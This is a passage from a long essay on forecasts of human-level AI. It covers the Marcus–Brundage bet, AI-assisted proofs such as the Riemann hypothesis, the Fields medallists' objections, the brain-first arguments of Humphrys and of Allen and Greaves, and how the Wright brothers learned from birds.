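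The next version may be harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to build better AI systems. Few ordinary people do much open-ended innovation, and they can't build better AI systems at all. Under Chollet's 2024 stopping rule, a task counts only if it is easy for ordinary people, so such a benchmark could measure something important without showing that AGI has not arrived.

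### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who later objected to Jensen Huang's announcement of AGI, published a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91 per cent, to break even, so he was very confident. They later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's own beliefs from the odds. They also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charities.

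Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, and may take months to do so. The judges will consider whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has done it. Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. The two left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

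They have also amended two of the tasks. Obituaries now have to match those in the New York Times for length and quality. The mathematical task originally covered arbitrary proofs from the literature, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to 20 papers from different fields. These papers rely on results that are already in computer libraries or only a few pages of proof away from them, and a system has to get all 20 right. The change helped Brundage by making the task easier, and a well-known sceptic agreed to it.

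The table shows the status of each task in early December 2026. "Open" means that the judges would need to hold a proper trial, not that machines have failed one.

| Task | Position |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Open |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Open |
| 3. Write engaging, accurate short biographies and obituaries | Open |
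| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Disputed |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Disputed |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help | Open |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Open |
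| 9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Disputed |
| 10. Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Looks met |

Legal briefs illustrate why a test is necessary. In hundreds of court cases, lawyers have cited precedents that a chatbot invented. Those cases show how careless people use whatever program is at hand, but the test's judges have to consider the best system that $1 million could buy.

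The best evidence on video games is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, where it learned unfamiliar games quickly and solved new puzzles in them. But "almost any new video game" includes fast three-dimensional games, where a player can't stop to think between moves. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, which is weaker evidence because people have been writing guides to that game for two decades.

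For programming, the difficult words are "reliably" and "bug-free". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can often complete very large software projects if it can easily check its own work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written early in 2026, mentions agents that completed work that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, though "not perfectly". Models have improved since then. A strict judge might still refuse to call any long program bug-free, but most professional programmers would also fail by that standard.

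There is less evidence about books and screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a related target its writer had set, that a model given a one-paragraph prompt should produce a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired example of the form. The writer asked two leading models, and both answered that AI had clearly not met it. The target reflects one person's taste and concerns a different kind of writing, so the result is only a hint about Pulitzers and Oscars.

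Four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, and a machine must complete at least two of them to reach eight. The two most likely are converting proofs and making a great discovery. If machines manage both but not the books or the screenplays, they will also need all six easier tasks, so Brundage could lose the bet because of a single invented precedent in a legal brief.

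*2025 in AI predictions* also records a shorter-term forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The AGI Society notes that when Marcus answered Huang in September 2026, he directly cited the bet's criteria, which a prominent optimist had accepted.

### From exam questions to open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for standards that nobody can quietly change, because a complete proof settles whether a theorem is true, while people can disagree for ever about whether a screenplay is good.

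FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is still a kind of exam. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems to have definite answers that a computer can mark. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version. A model can sometimes reach the right answer without being able to prove it, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about its reasoning. A proof that solves an open problem removes that doubt, and the answer cannot have leaked beforehand because nobody knew it.

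AI made surprisingly fast progress on unsolved problems in mathematics. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough". Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists the results that followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, perhaps the best-known problem in its field. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about equations built from polynomials. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came on 8 September, after thousands of agents had worked in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

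### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the most famous problem of all, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the endless sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is ½.

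These points matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. If Riemann was right, the estimate is off by at most √x × ln x ÷ (8π) for all but small values of *x*. When *x* is a trillion, √x is a million and ln x is about 27.6, so the error is at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003 per cent of the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. People had already counted the primes that far and knew the estimate was good, but only a proof could guarantee it for every larger number.

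Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write arguments so precisely that a computer can check each step. It ran to about 17 million lines. A day later, two groups that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed that the proof was correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they had to establish that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof relied on no unproven assumptions, and that the final statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. They had to check the statement because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

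In late 2025, the mathematician Emily Riehl named formal proof as a standard that AI was far from meeting on problems like those she studies. UDN's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025) claimed that a program called Aristotle refuted her within days by proving one of Erdős's problems in Lean. That claim was premature, since the solution was short and fairly easy, but a year later Riehl's view was much harder to defend.

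How much the proof reveals about AI depends on what people thought a proof would require. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, from that March. Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are "pretty sure" a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems to fit this description. Alpöge says that he and Claude adapted an older argument about a simpler, related problem, using new ideas from a different branch of mathematics. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had found mostly familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the new proof looked very different to him at first glance.

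Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, as saying that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. A canary is a warning sign, not a sufficient test of general intelligence. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Hofstadter's guess about chess is a good reason to take this possibility seriously. But the proof was one of hundreds of successes in many branches of mathematics, by models that also write software and letters, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

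For the ninth task in the bet, the main obstacle is the human contribution. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and chose the line of attack, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also notes that OpenAI credited its solution to mathematicians and AI models working together. Judges who accept such collaboration as "little or no human involvement" will still have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science. AI looks more likely to pass the tenth task. A model that can write 17 million correct lines of Lean should be able to formalise an ordinary paper. However, the test requires 20 papers by other people, and Alpöge and Claude were formalising their own argument.

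### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They accepted that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But they objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they see solving them as "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

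They argued that solved problems used to be a good proxy for understanding because a person's solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly or isolated what is new. If the results arrive faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will go up without a matching gain in understanding.

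A sceptical reader might suspect the medallists of moving the goalposts. They made their careers by solving hard problems, and they announced that solving problems was not the point the week a machine solved one. Some of the evidence supports this suspicion. Plus Magazine (2026) reports that Tao told an international congress in July that mathematicians should respond to AI by "(re-)defining our goals". Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, adds that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier.

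But the view is much older than the machines. Collas (2026) quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, another Fields medallist: "What we are producing is human understanding." Thurston was partly thinking of an earlier dispute over computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through far more cases than anyone could check by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they did not really doubt that it was correct, but wanted to understand why the theorem was true. James Maynard of Oxford, who signed the declaration, had much the same reaction to the Riemann proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Alpöge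 admits that he does not fully understand it either.

The claim that understanding is *the* primary goal is newer. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?* (2024), Tao recalled noticing as a student that mathematicians pursue different things, and that some simply want to solve the hardest problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, is one of them. Quanta's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so.

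Timothy Gowers, also a medallist, refused to sign partly for this reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum that he first set out 25 years ago. Mathematicians at one end want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while those at the other end want understanding and value problems as the means. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Gowers seems to be right about this, because the medallists presented a view that many mathematicians had long held as if all mathematicians shared it.

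It is also unclear how firm a standard understanding is. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians accept it anyway, and they may come to accept long AI proofs too.

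The declaration does not support the goalpost argument. Its signatories were discussing what mathematics is for, and they thought human understanding was missing. They did not deny that AI is intelligent, or say what more it would have to do before they called it intelligent. If nobody can follow Claude's proof, mathematicians lose something, but that is hardly evidence that Claude lacks ability.

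Gowers's own research bears more directly on the brain-first argument. He leads a group at Cambridge that has tried to get computers to prove interesting theorems by first working out how people prove them. He writes that language models can now clearly prove such theorems without the group's insights, which has removed one of the main reasons for the work. He still thinks it is worth finding out how people do it, which nobody has yet done.

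## Two forecasts that biology would have to come first

Language models learned to prove hard theorems before Gowers's group had worked out how people prove them. Two detailed versions of the brain-first argument had implied that this was impossible or a very long time away, and both gave dates. Mark Humphrys, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, presented the first in a talk at Cambridge in August 1997. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the second in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011.

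### Humphrys's case for starting with animals

In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*, Humphrys (1997) thought that machine intelligence was possible. He noted that several well-known thinkers had tried to prove otherwise, but none of their attempts had gained much momentum. His doubts were practical, and his argument had four steps.

1. AI researchers began at the wrong end. They worked on chess and theorem proving because those skills impress people, and neglected walking because nobody can impress a friend by walking.
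2. Adult intelligence rests on the abilities of animals and small children. Common sense and emotion seem to come from long experience of the world and of other people, more than from logical deduction.
3. Researchers should therefore build artificial animals first. Once a machine can find its way around the world, language and reasoning may follow fairly easily.
4. Even then, machines would need a culture of their own to get as far as human intelligence, and we can't give them one.

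Humphrys based the third step on the timing of evolution. Evolution took about 3 billion years to produce apes, and then only another 2 million or so to produce language and the other things that impress us. If the whole period were one year, those 2 million years would be roughly the last six hours.

The fourth step gave the talk its title. Humphrys had once visited the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Sunday and found Cog, a robot torso with arms and two cameras for eyes, alone in a dark laboratory. He felt sorry for it, which he admitted was mad, but it made him think about how young animals grow up among parents and playmates, and how little of that any robot gets. He thought machines would have to live together in large numbers and develop their own societies and languages. He argued that we could not build and house millions of them because "the planet is already full".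 He expected progress to stop at about the level of *Homo erectus*, an early human species.

In 1997, Humphrys compared AI to physics before Newton and guessed that the field had "a good one or two hundred years left to run", or until some time between 2097 and 2197. He saw no obvious route from the "rather useless robots and brittle software programs" of the day to human-level intelligence. Researchers would need a long series of new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading had just predicted human-level AI within our lifetimes. Humphrys disagreed, concluding that "we won't see full AI in our lives", although he thought we should live long enough to get a good idea of whether it is possible.

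In this middle version of the brain-first argument, Humphrys required a much better understanding of the animal abilities beneath human behaviour, but not a complete account of the brain. In his talk *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (2000), he called AI a branch of cognitive science, part of our understanding of ourselves and other animals. Under that definition, as under Schank's scientific one, no machine built without the biology could prove him wrong. His 1997 talk is easier to test because he listed what machines would and would not do.

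### Moravec's paradox

Humphrys's first two steps rest on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for something like a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing a cup feels easier than doing algebra because evolution has built elaborate machinery for vision, most of which works without our noticing, but none for algebra. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be to engineer, and the oldest skills should be the hardest to copy. Many early AI researchers, having made good progress on logic and algebra, had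 instead expected vision and common sense to follow soon.

Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who built Cog, concluded in the 1980s that he should build machines with "No cognition. Just sensing and action." His control programs had layers, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. The lowest layer might turn the robot away from obstacles, the next might make it wander, and a third might send it towards something worth exploring. The lower layers kept working whatever the higher ones did, and a higher layer took over only when it had its own command to send. Such a robot can avoid a chair leg without a map of the room, because it turns when it senses the leg.

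This approach worked well for simple machines. The introduction to *Steps Towards Super Intelligence*, a recorded lecture by Brooks, credits it with robots on Mars, thousands of bomb-disposal robots in Afghanistan and Iraq, and robot vacuum cleaners in tens of millions of homes. None of these machines has developed language.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict anything. He thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. They have no reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as putting ten names in alphabetical order, or tasks that are hopeless for both, such as forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so a pattern appears even if no law produces it. Face and voice recognition support his doubts, because Moravec counted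 both as ancient skills and ordinary phones can now do both.

If Moravec was right that movement is harder to engineer than reasoning, we should expect machines to reason first and move well later. Humphrys expected the reverse because he also thought reasoning depended on the animal skills. Those skills did come first in our ancestors, but that doesn't show that engineers have to follow the same order.

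### Which abilities came first

By 2026, engineers had built language models that could pass for people in typed conversation, write very large programs and solve famous mathematical problems, even though nobody had built an artificial dog first.

Robots have improved a great deal since 1997, when Humphrys said that anyone afraid of them should go to a robotics conference and watch them fall over. He had heard that in that summer's robot football competition, the losing player scored all five goals, including three own goals. In April 2025 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 2 hours 40 minutes, although its handlers had to change its batteries and several other robots fell or broke down.

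Housework is harder for robots than running, because every home is different and the objects in it bend, slip and break. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household humanoid, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Language models were already performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad that year, before robots could do general housework on their own.

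Humphrys was right about how robots would learn to walk. He said that most of us can walk but can't explain how we do it, so nobody could write the skill down as a set of rules. A robot would have to "thrash about" until the numbers inside it settled at values that produced the right behaviour. Engineers now often train walking robots in much this way, but in simulation, where thousands of virtual copies can practise at once and fall without damage.

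Humphrys could have applied the same reasoning to language, which is also easier to learn than to explain, since native speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. But he grouped language with abstract reasoning, at the end of the path from insects to people, and expected the learning machines of the next thirty years to be "silent, pre-linguistic, animal-like".

The supply of examples probably explains the actual order better than evolution does. Developers could train language models on the enormous amount of text people had written, but they had no comparable record of the pressure a hand applies when it folds a shirt or loosens a lid. This would also explain why machines learned to recognise faces fairly early, since people had taken so many photographs.

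The same text undermines Humphrys's fourth step. He was right that a machine could not get far without a culture, because a network trained on nothing people had written could not discuss a novel or prove a theorem about prime numbers in our notation. But machines could learn from our culture instead of developing their own. They also don't need living space. The thousands of agents that OpenAI ran in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem took up room only in data centres.

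### Cars that take drunks home

Driving is somewhere between walking and conversation. A driver has to see, steer and guess what other people will do, but doesn't need to handle objects or say much. Humphrys predicted that cars would one day take drunk people home "like loyal horses", and would give the same freedom to children, the old and the blind.

That has largely happened in some American cities, with taxis in place of privately owned cars. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found in its own analysis that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. The mileage is large enough that the result is unlikely to be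 due to chance.

The cars still make mistakes that few sober drivers would make. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

Driving also complicates the account of which abilities came first. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, before most people had heard of a language model. So one useful skill of sensing and movement did arrive early, in a small area that the company had mapped in detail, although language models did not build on it.

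The table compares Humphrys's other predictions with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Prediction in 1997 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaners might follow robot lawnmowers | Right, though stairs remain a problem, as he expected |
| Machines that learn will become mainstream within thirty years | Right |
| Those machines will be silent and like animals | Wrong for the most widely used ones, which talk |
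| Family robots will let people know where their loved ones are | Right about the service, but phones provide it |
| With all cars networked, towns will scrap road signs and traffic lights | Has not happened |
| Chess programs, expert systems and the like will continue to lack common sense | Right about those programs |
| Full AI will not come in our lives | Undecided |

As Humphrys predicted, expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists, never acquired common sense. But Humphrys wrongly supposed that the only alternative was artificial animals, since language models are neither expert systems nor artificial animals.

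By "full AI" Humphrys meant an artificial human, and he hoped that machines would eventually be conscious as well as able to learn, speak and reason. Nobody has built such a machine. He expected it to take so long largely because he thought a whole zoology of machines had to come first. Without that premise, he would need another reason for his forecast of the date, though it might still prove right if dependable robots or consciousness need another century of work.

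### Three routes to human-level AI

Allen and Greaves were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a *singularity* in 2045. This is the point when machines become so much more capable than people, and improve so quickly, that nobody can foresee what follows. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a 2024 sequel to the book Allen and Greaves had in mind. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes him as still expecting us to extend our minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

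In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". Kurzweil's forecasts rely heavily on the steady growth of computing power. Allen and Greaves replied that a singularity would need far more capable software, and that faster computers would only run existing software faster. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

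AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), an analysis by a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the argument in numbered steps. There are three ways to get the software:

1. Scientists could reach a detailed understanding of the brain, which programmers would then use.
2. Engineers could duplicate a brain by scanning it and copying what they find.
3. AI researchers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

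Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. The first would need a massive acceleration in brain science, where unpredictable flashes of insight come between long periods of slow laboratory work. The second needs both a good scan and an understanding of how each part behaves, or the copy will not run. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone. On the third, they saw no sign that AI research was close to success or speeding up.

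Even if three routes are each unlikely to succeed, there can be a fair chance that at least one will. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by 2045. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If all three depended on overcoming the same obstacle, so that they succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 10 per cent. Allen and Greaves thought that one obstacle affected all three.

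### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves called this obstacle the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it, so each further step takes more work than the last. They thought that the brain was an extreme case. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular rows, but evolution and experience have refined every circuit in the brain separately, and closer study keeps revealing more variation.

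In *The Complexity Brake*, a short blog post, Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that new ideas sometimes reverse the trend, and that the world had seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both have a point. Newton's laws let people predict the motion of the planets with a few lines of mathematics, but they also raised questions that physicists worked on for centuries. The simplification may be enough for engineers, who can use a theory without answering every question it raises.

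Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read the book he was criticising. His main arguments appear in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin that quotes both sides at length. Allen and Greaves had said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his name for the exponential growth of information technology, was not a physical law and would work only until it didn't. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the gas as a whole is highly predictable. He thought that individual inventions were similarly hard to predict but that the overall trend was highly predictable. For example, when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, they looked for another technology and the trend continued.

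The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Physicists can explain why the random movements of a vast number of molecules average out. Inventions are far fewer and depend on one another, so their irregularities aren't similarly guaranteed to cancel out. More importantly, a trend in computing power doesn't show when anybody will find the right software, which was Allen and Greaves's question.

Kurzweil's reply about the brain was better. He argued that if every circuit had its own design, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the genome holds the brain's design, and he estimated that it contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so if the design were 50 million bytes, each byte would have to account for 2 million connections. The brain must therefore repeat the same patterns many times, and scientists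 who understood those patterns would not have to study each circuit separately.

This counts against the claim that evolution has shaped every circuit individually, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet for decades nobody could write a formula that judged a position well. Allen and Greaves had also mentioned the effects of experience, which the genome does not record. Kurzweil accepted that learning adds significant information, but replied that AI systems can learn too.

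He also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He hoped that brain research would suggest ways to speed up AI, but noted that much of AI had already progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". This is the weak version of the brain-first argument, and the remark has held up better than his analogy with gases.

The writer at Al Fin thought Allen was more realistic, and went further than he had. In the post, the writer warned researchers not to assume that they could imitate networks of neurons to a certain level of accuracy and then vastly expand the model until it reached human-level intelligence. The writer called this a "dead end trap" that would waste many billions of dollars. Developers have since spent far more than that on expanding networks of very crude artificial neurons, which produced the language models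 of 2026. Those models may yet fall short of human-level intelligence, but the approach has hardly been a dead end.

### The 2011 argument in 2026

Allen and Greaves's deadlines, 2045 and the end of the century, are still nineteen and more than seventy years away. A machine could also reach human level without causing a singularity. AI Impacts blurs this distinction by giving the essay's conclusion as "We will not have human-level AI by 2045", a stronger claim than the one in its title. If a machine reached human level in 2029, the AI Impacts version would be false, but Allen and Greaves might still be right.

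They supported their forecast with two examples of how brittle programs were, and both can already be tested against later systems. A program that played excellent chess could not use that skill to play other games, and the best medical diagnosis programs, despite their detailed information about the body, could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a great sense of balance. In 2017, AlphaZero used a single method to master three board games, although it had to be trained separately for each. Current language models can explain why a tightrope walker needs good balance.

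The essay's brain-first claim has held up worst. Allen and Greaves wrote that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Taken literally, this rules out their own third route, building an equivalent from scratch, because the first route would have to be completed beforehand. Programmers have now built software that converses, proves theorems and earns money at freelance work, while scientists are still far from a detailed understanding of human cognition. Allen and Greaves could answer that a singularity needs more than these abilities and that the missing part does depend on understanding the brain, but they would have to name that part to make the answer testable.

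They were right that computing power alone would not be enough. AlphaGo needed a new way to judge positions as well as fast chips, and the models that followed needed new network designs and training methods. They were also right that big advances don't arrive when predicted. But advances can come early too, and a computer mastered Go some eighty years before Piet Hut guessed it would.

AI Impacts had identified the weakness in 2015. Allen and Greaves said that progress was slow and the distance great, but they quantified neither, and nobody can calculate an arrival date without both numbers. AI Impacts concluded that they had given too little support for their argument to be judged, that people with at least as much expertise disagreed, and that the question needed comparable measures of progress in brain science and in AI. AI now has many such measures, and several, including the Remote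 Labor Index, show very fast progress. There is still no accepted scale for how much of the brain scientists understand, so anyone who predicts that AI must wait for brain science cannot say how long the wait will be.

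## Birds, aeroplanes and steam engines

The most common reply to the brain-first argument is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Engineers learned to fly without copying birds, so they should be able to build intelligent machines without copying brains. Allen and Greaves used birds to make the opposite point, that anatomy alone does not explain flight. The inventors of the aeroplane did not know exactly how birds fly, but they watched them closely and learned more from them than one would expect from this reply.

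### What inventors took from birds

Sir George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, made the most important departure from copying birds in 1799. A bird's wings both hold it up and drive it forward, so earlier inventors had tried flapping wings. Cayley designed an aircraft with fixed wings to hold it up and separate paddles to drive it forward. But he reached this design partly by watching birds, because he had noticed that large ones can glide for some time with their wings still. He also whirled small surfaces on the end of an arm to measure how much the air lifted them.

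The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied storks and in 1889 published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. His measurements showed that a curved wing, like a bird's, lifts better than a flat one. He made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. He had also planned to propel his machines with flapping wing tips, but successful aeroplanes did not use them.

His death revived the interest of Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio. An introduction to Orville Wright's *How We Made the First Flight* quotes him recalling that a book on ornithology increased their interest in 1899. They saw nothing in a bird that people could not build on a larger scale.

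Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by swinging his body. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), a letter to an engineer who had built gliders, Wilbur wrote that birds must have a more energetic method. He had watched buzzards tipped over by gusts and believed they righted themselves by twisting the tips of their wings. When a bird turns the rear edge of its left wingtip down and that of its right wingtip up, the left wing meets the air at a steeper angle and rises, so the bird rolls to the right. Wilbur told Chanute he would use the same principle, now called *wing warping*. *The Wrights*, a Library of Congress page, says the critical insight came while he was absent-mindedly twisting a bicycle-tube box. The accounts are compatible, because he learned from the box how to build a stiff pair of wings that could still twist.

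Almost every earlier designer had set the wings in a shallow V to keep the machine level. The Wright brothers rejected the V, and Wilbur had evidence against it from birds. His *Observations on Soaring* (1900) records that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level.

The strong version of the brain-first argument, applied to flight, is false. In a 1901 talk, reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur said that nobody knew for certain what kept a soaring bird up, though it was probably a rising current of air. The middle version, that engineers need some principle from living things, is more plausible, because the Wrights probably got their method of control from buzzards. But they might have found it elsewhere. An Englishman, Matthew Boulton, had patented hinged flaps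 for the same purpose in 1868, and flaps of that kind soon replaced the Wrights' wing warping.

### What the Wrights measured for themselves

To work out how large a wing they needed, the Wrights used an equation that NASA gives as:

L = k × V² × A × c

L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour and A the area of the wing in square feet. The number k, called *Smeaton's coefficient*, is the force in pounds that a wind of one mile per hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it squarely. The *lift coefficient*, c, is the lift of a particular wing at a particular angle divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area.

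The accepted value of k was 0.005. It dated back to work on windmills that the engineer John Smeaton published in 1759, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that other people derived the number. According to NASA, published values were as low as 0.0027. The force was hard to measure because air flows unsteadily past a flat plate.

The brothers' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, and Lilienthal's table gave a lift coefficient of 0.545 at an angle of three degrees. In a wind of 17 miles per hour, the equation predicts a lift of 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or 243 pounds. The glider and its pilot weighed 240 pounds, so it should have been just able to fly as a kite with a man aboard. But a wind of that speed would not hold up even the glider alone, which weighed 100 pounds.

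Wilbur's measurements of the glider gave a k of about 0.0033. This lowers the predicted lift to 160 pounds, so the accepted coefficient had overstated the lift by about half. But 160 pounds is still far too high. Wilbur's talk gave other reasons for the shortfall, two of which are easy to add to the calculation.

| Figures used | Predicted lift |
|---|---|
| Accepted figures | 243 lb |
| k reduced to 0.0033 | 160 lb |
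| Wind speed also corrected, because the wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high | 121 lb |
| Lift coefficient also corrected, because 0.545 was nearly 50 per cent too high | 81 lb |

The last figure is a third of the first, which agrees closely with Wilbur's report that the glider lifted scarcely a third of the calculated amount. The agreement is partly luck, because his estimates were rough. In the talk he said only that the error in k was "at least 20 per cent", and he thought that placing one wing above the other had also reduced the lift somewhat.

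The brothers tested Lilienthal's figures separately, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* explains. They first mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel lying on its side. If Lilienthal's table was right, the forces on the two would balance and the wheel would stay still, but it turned. The device was too crude for accurate measurement, so in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end.

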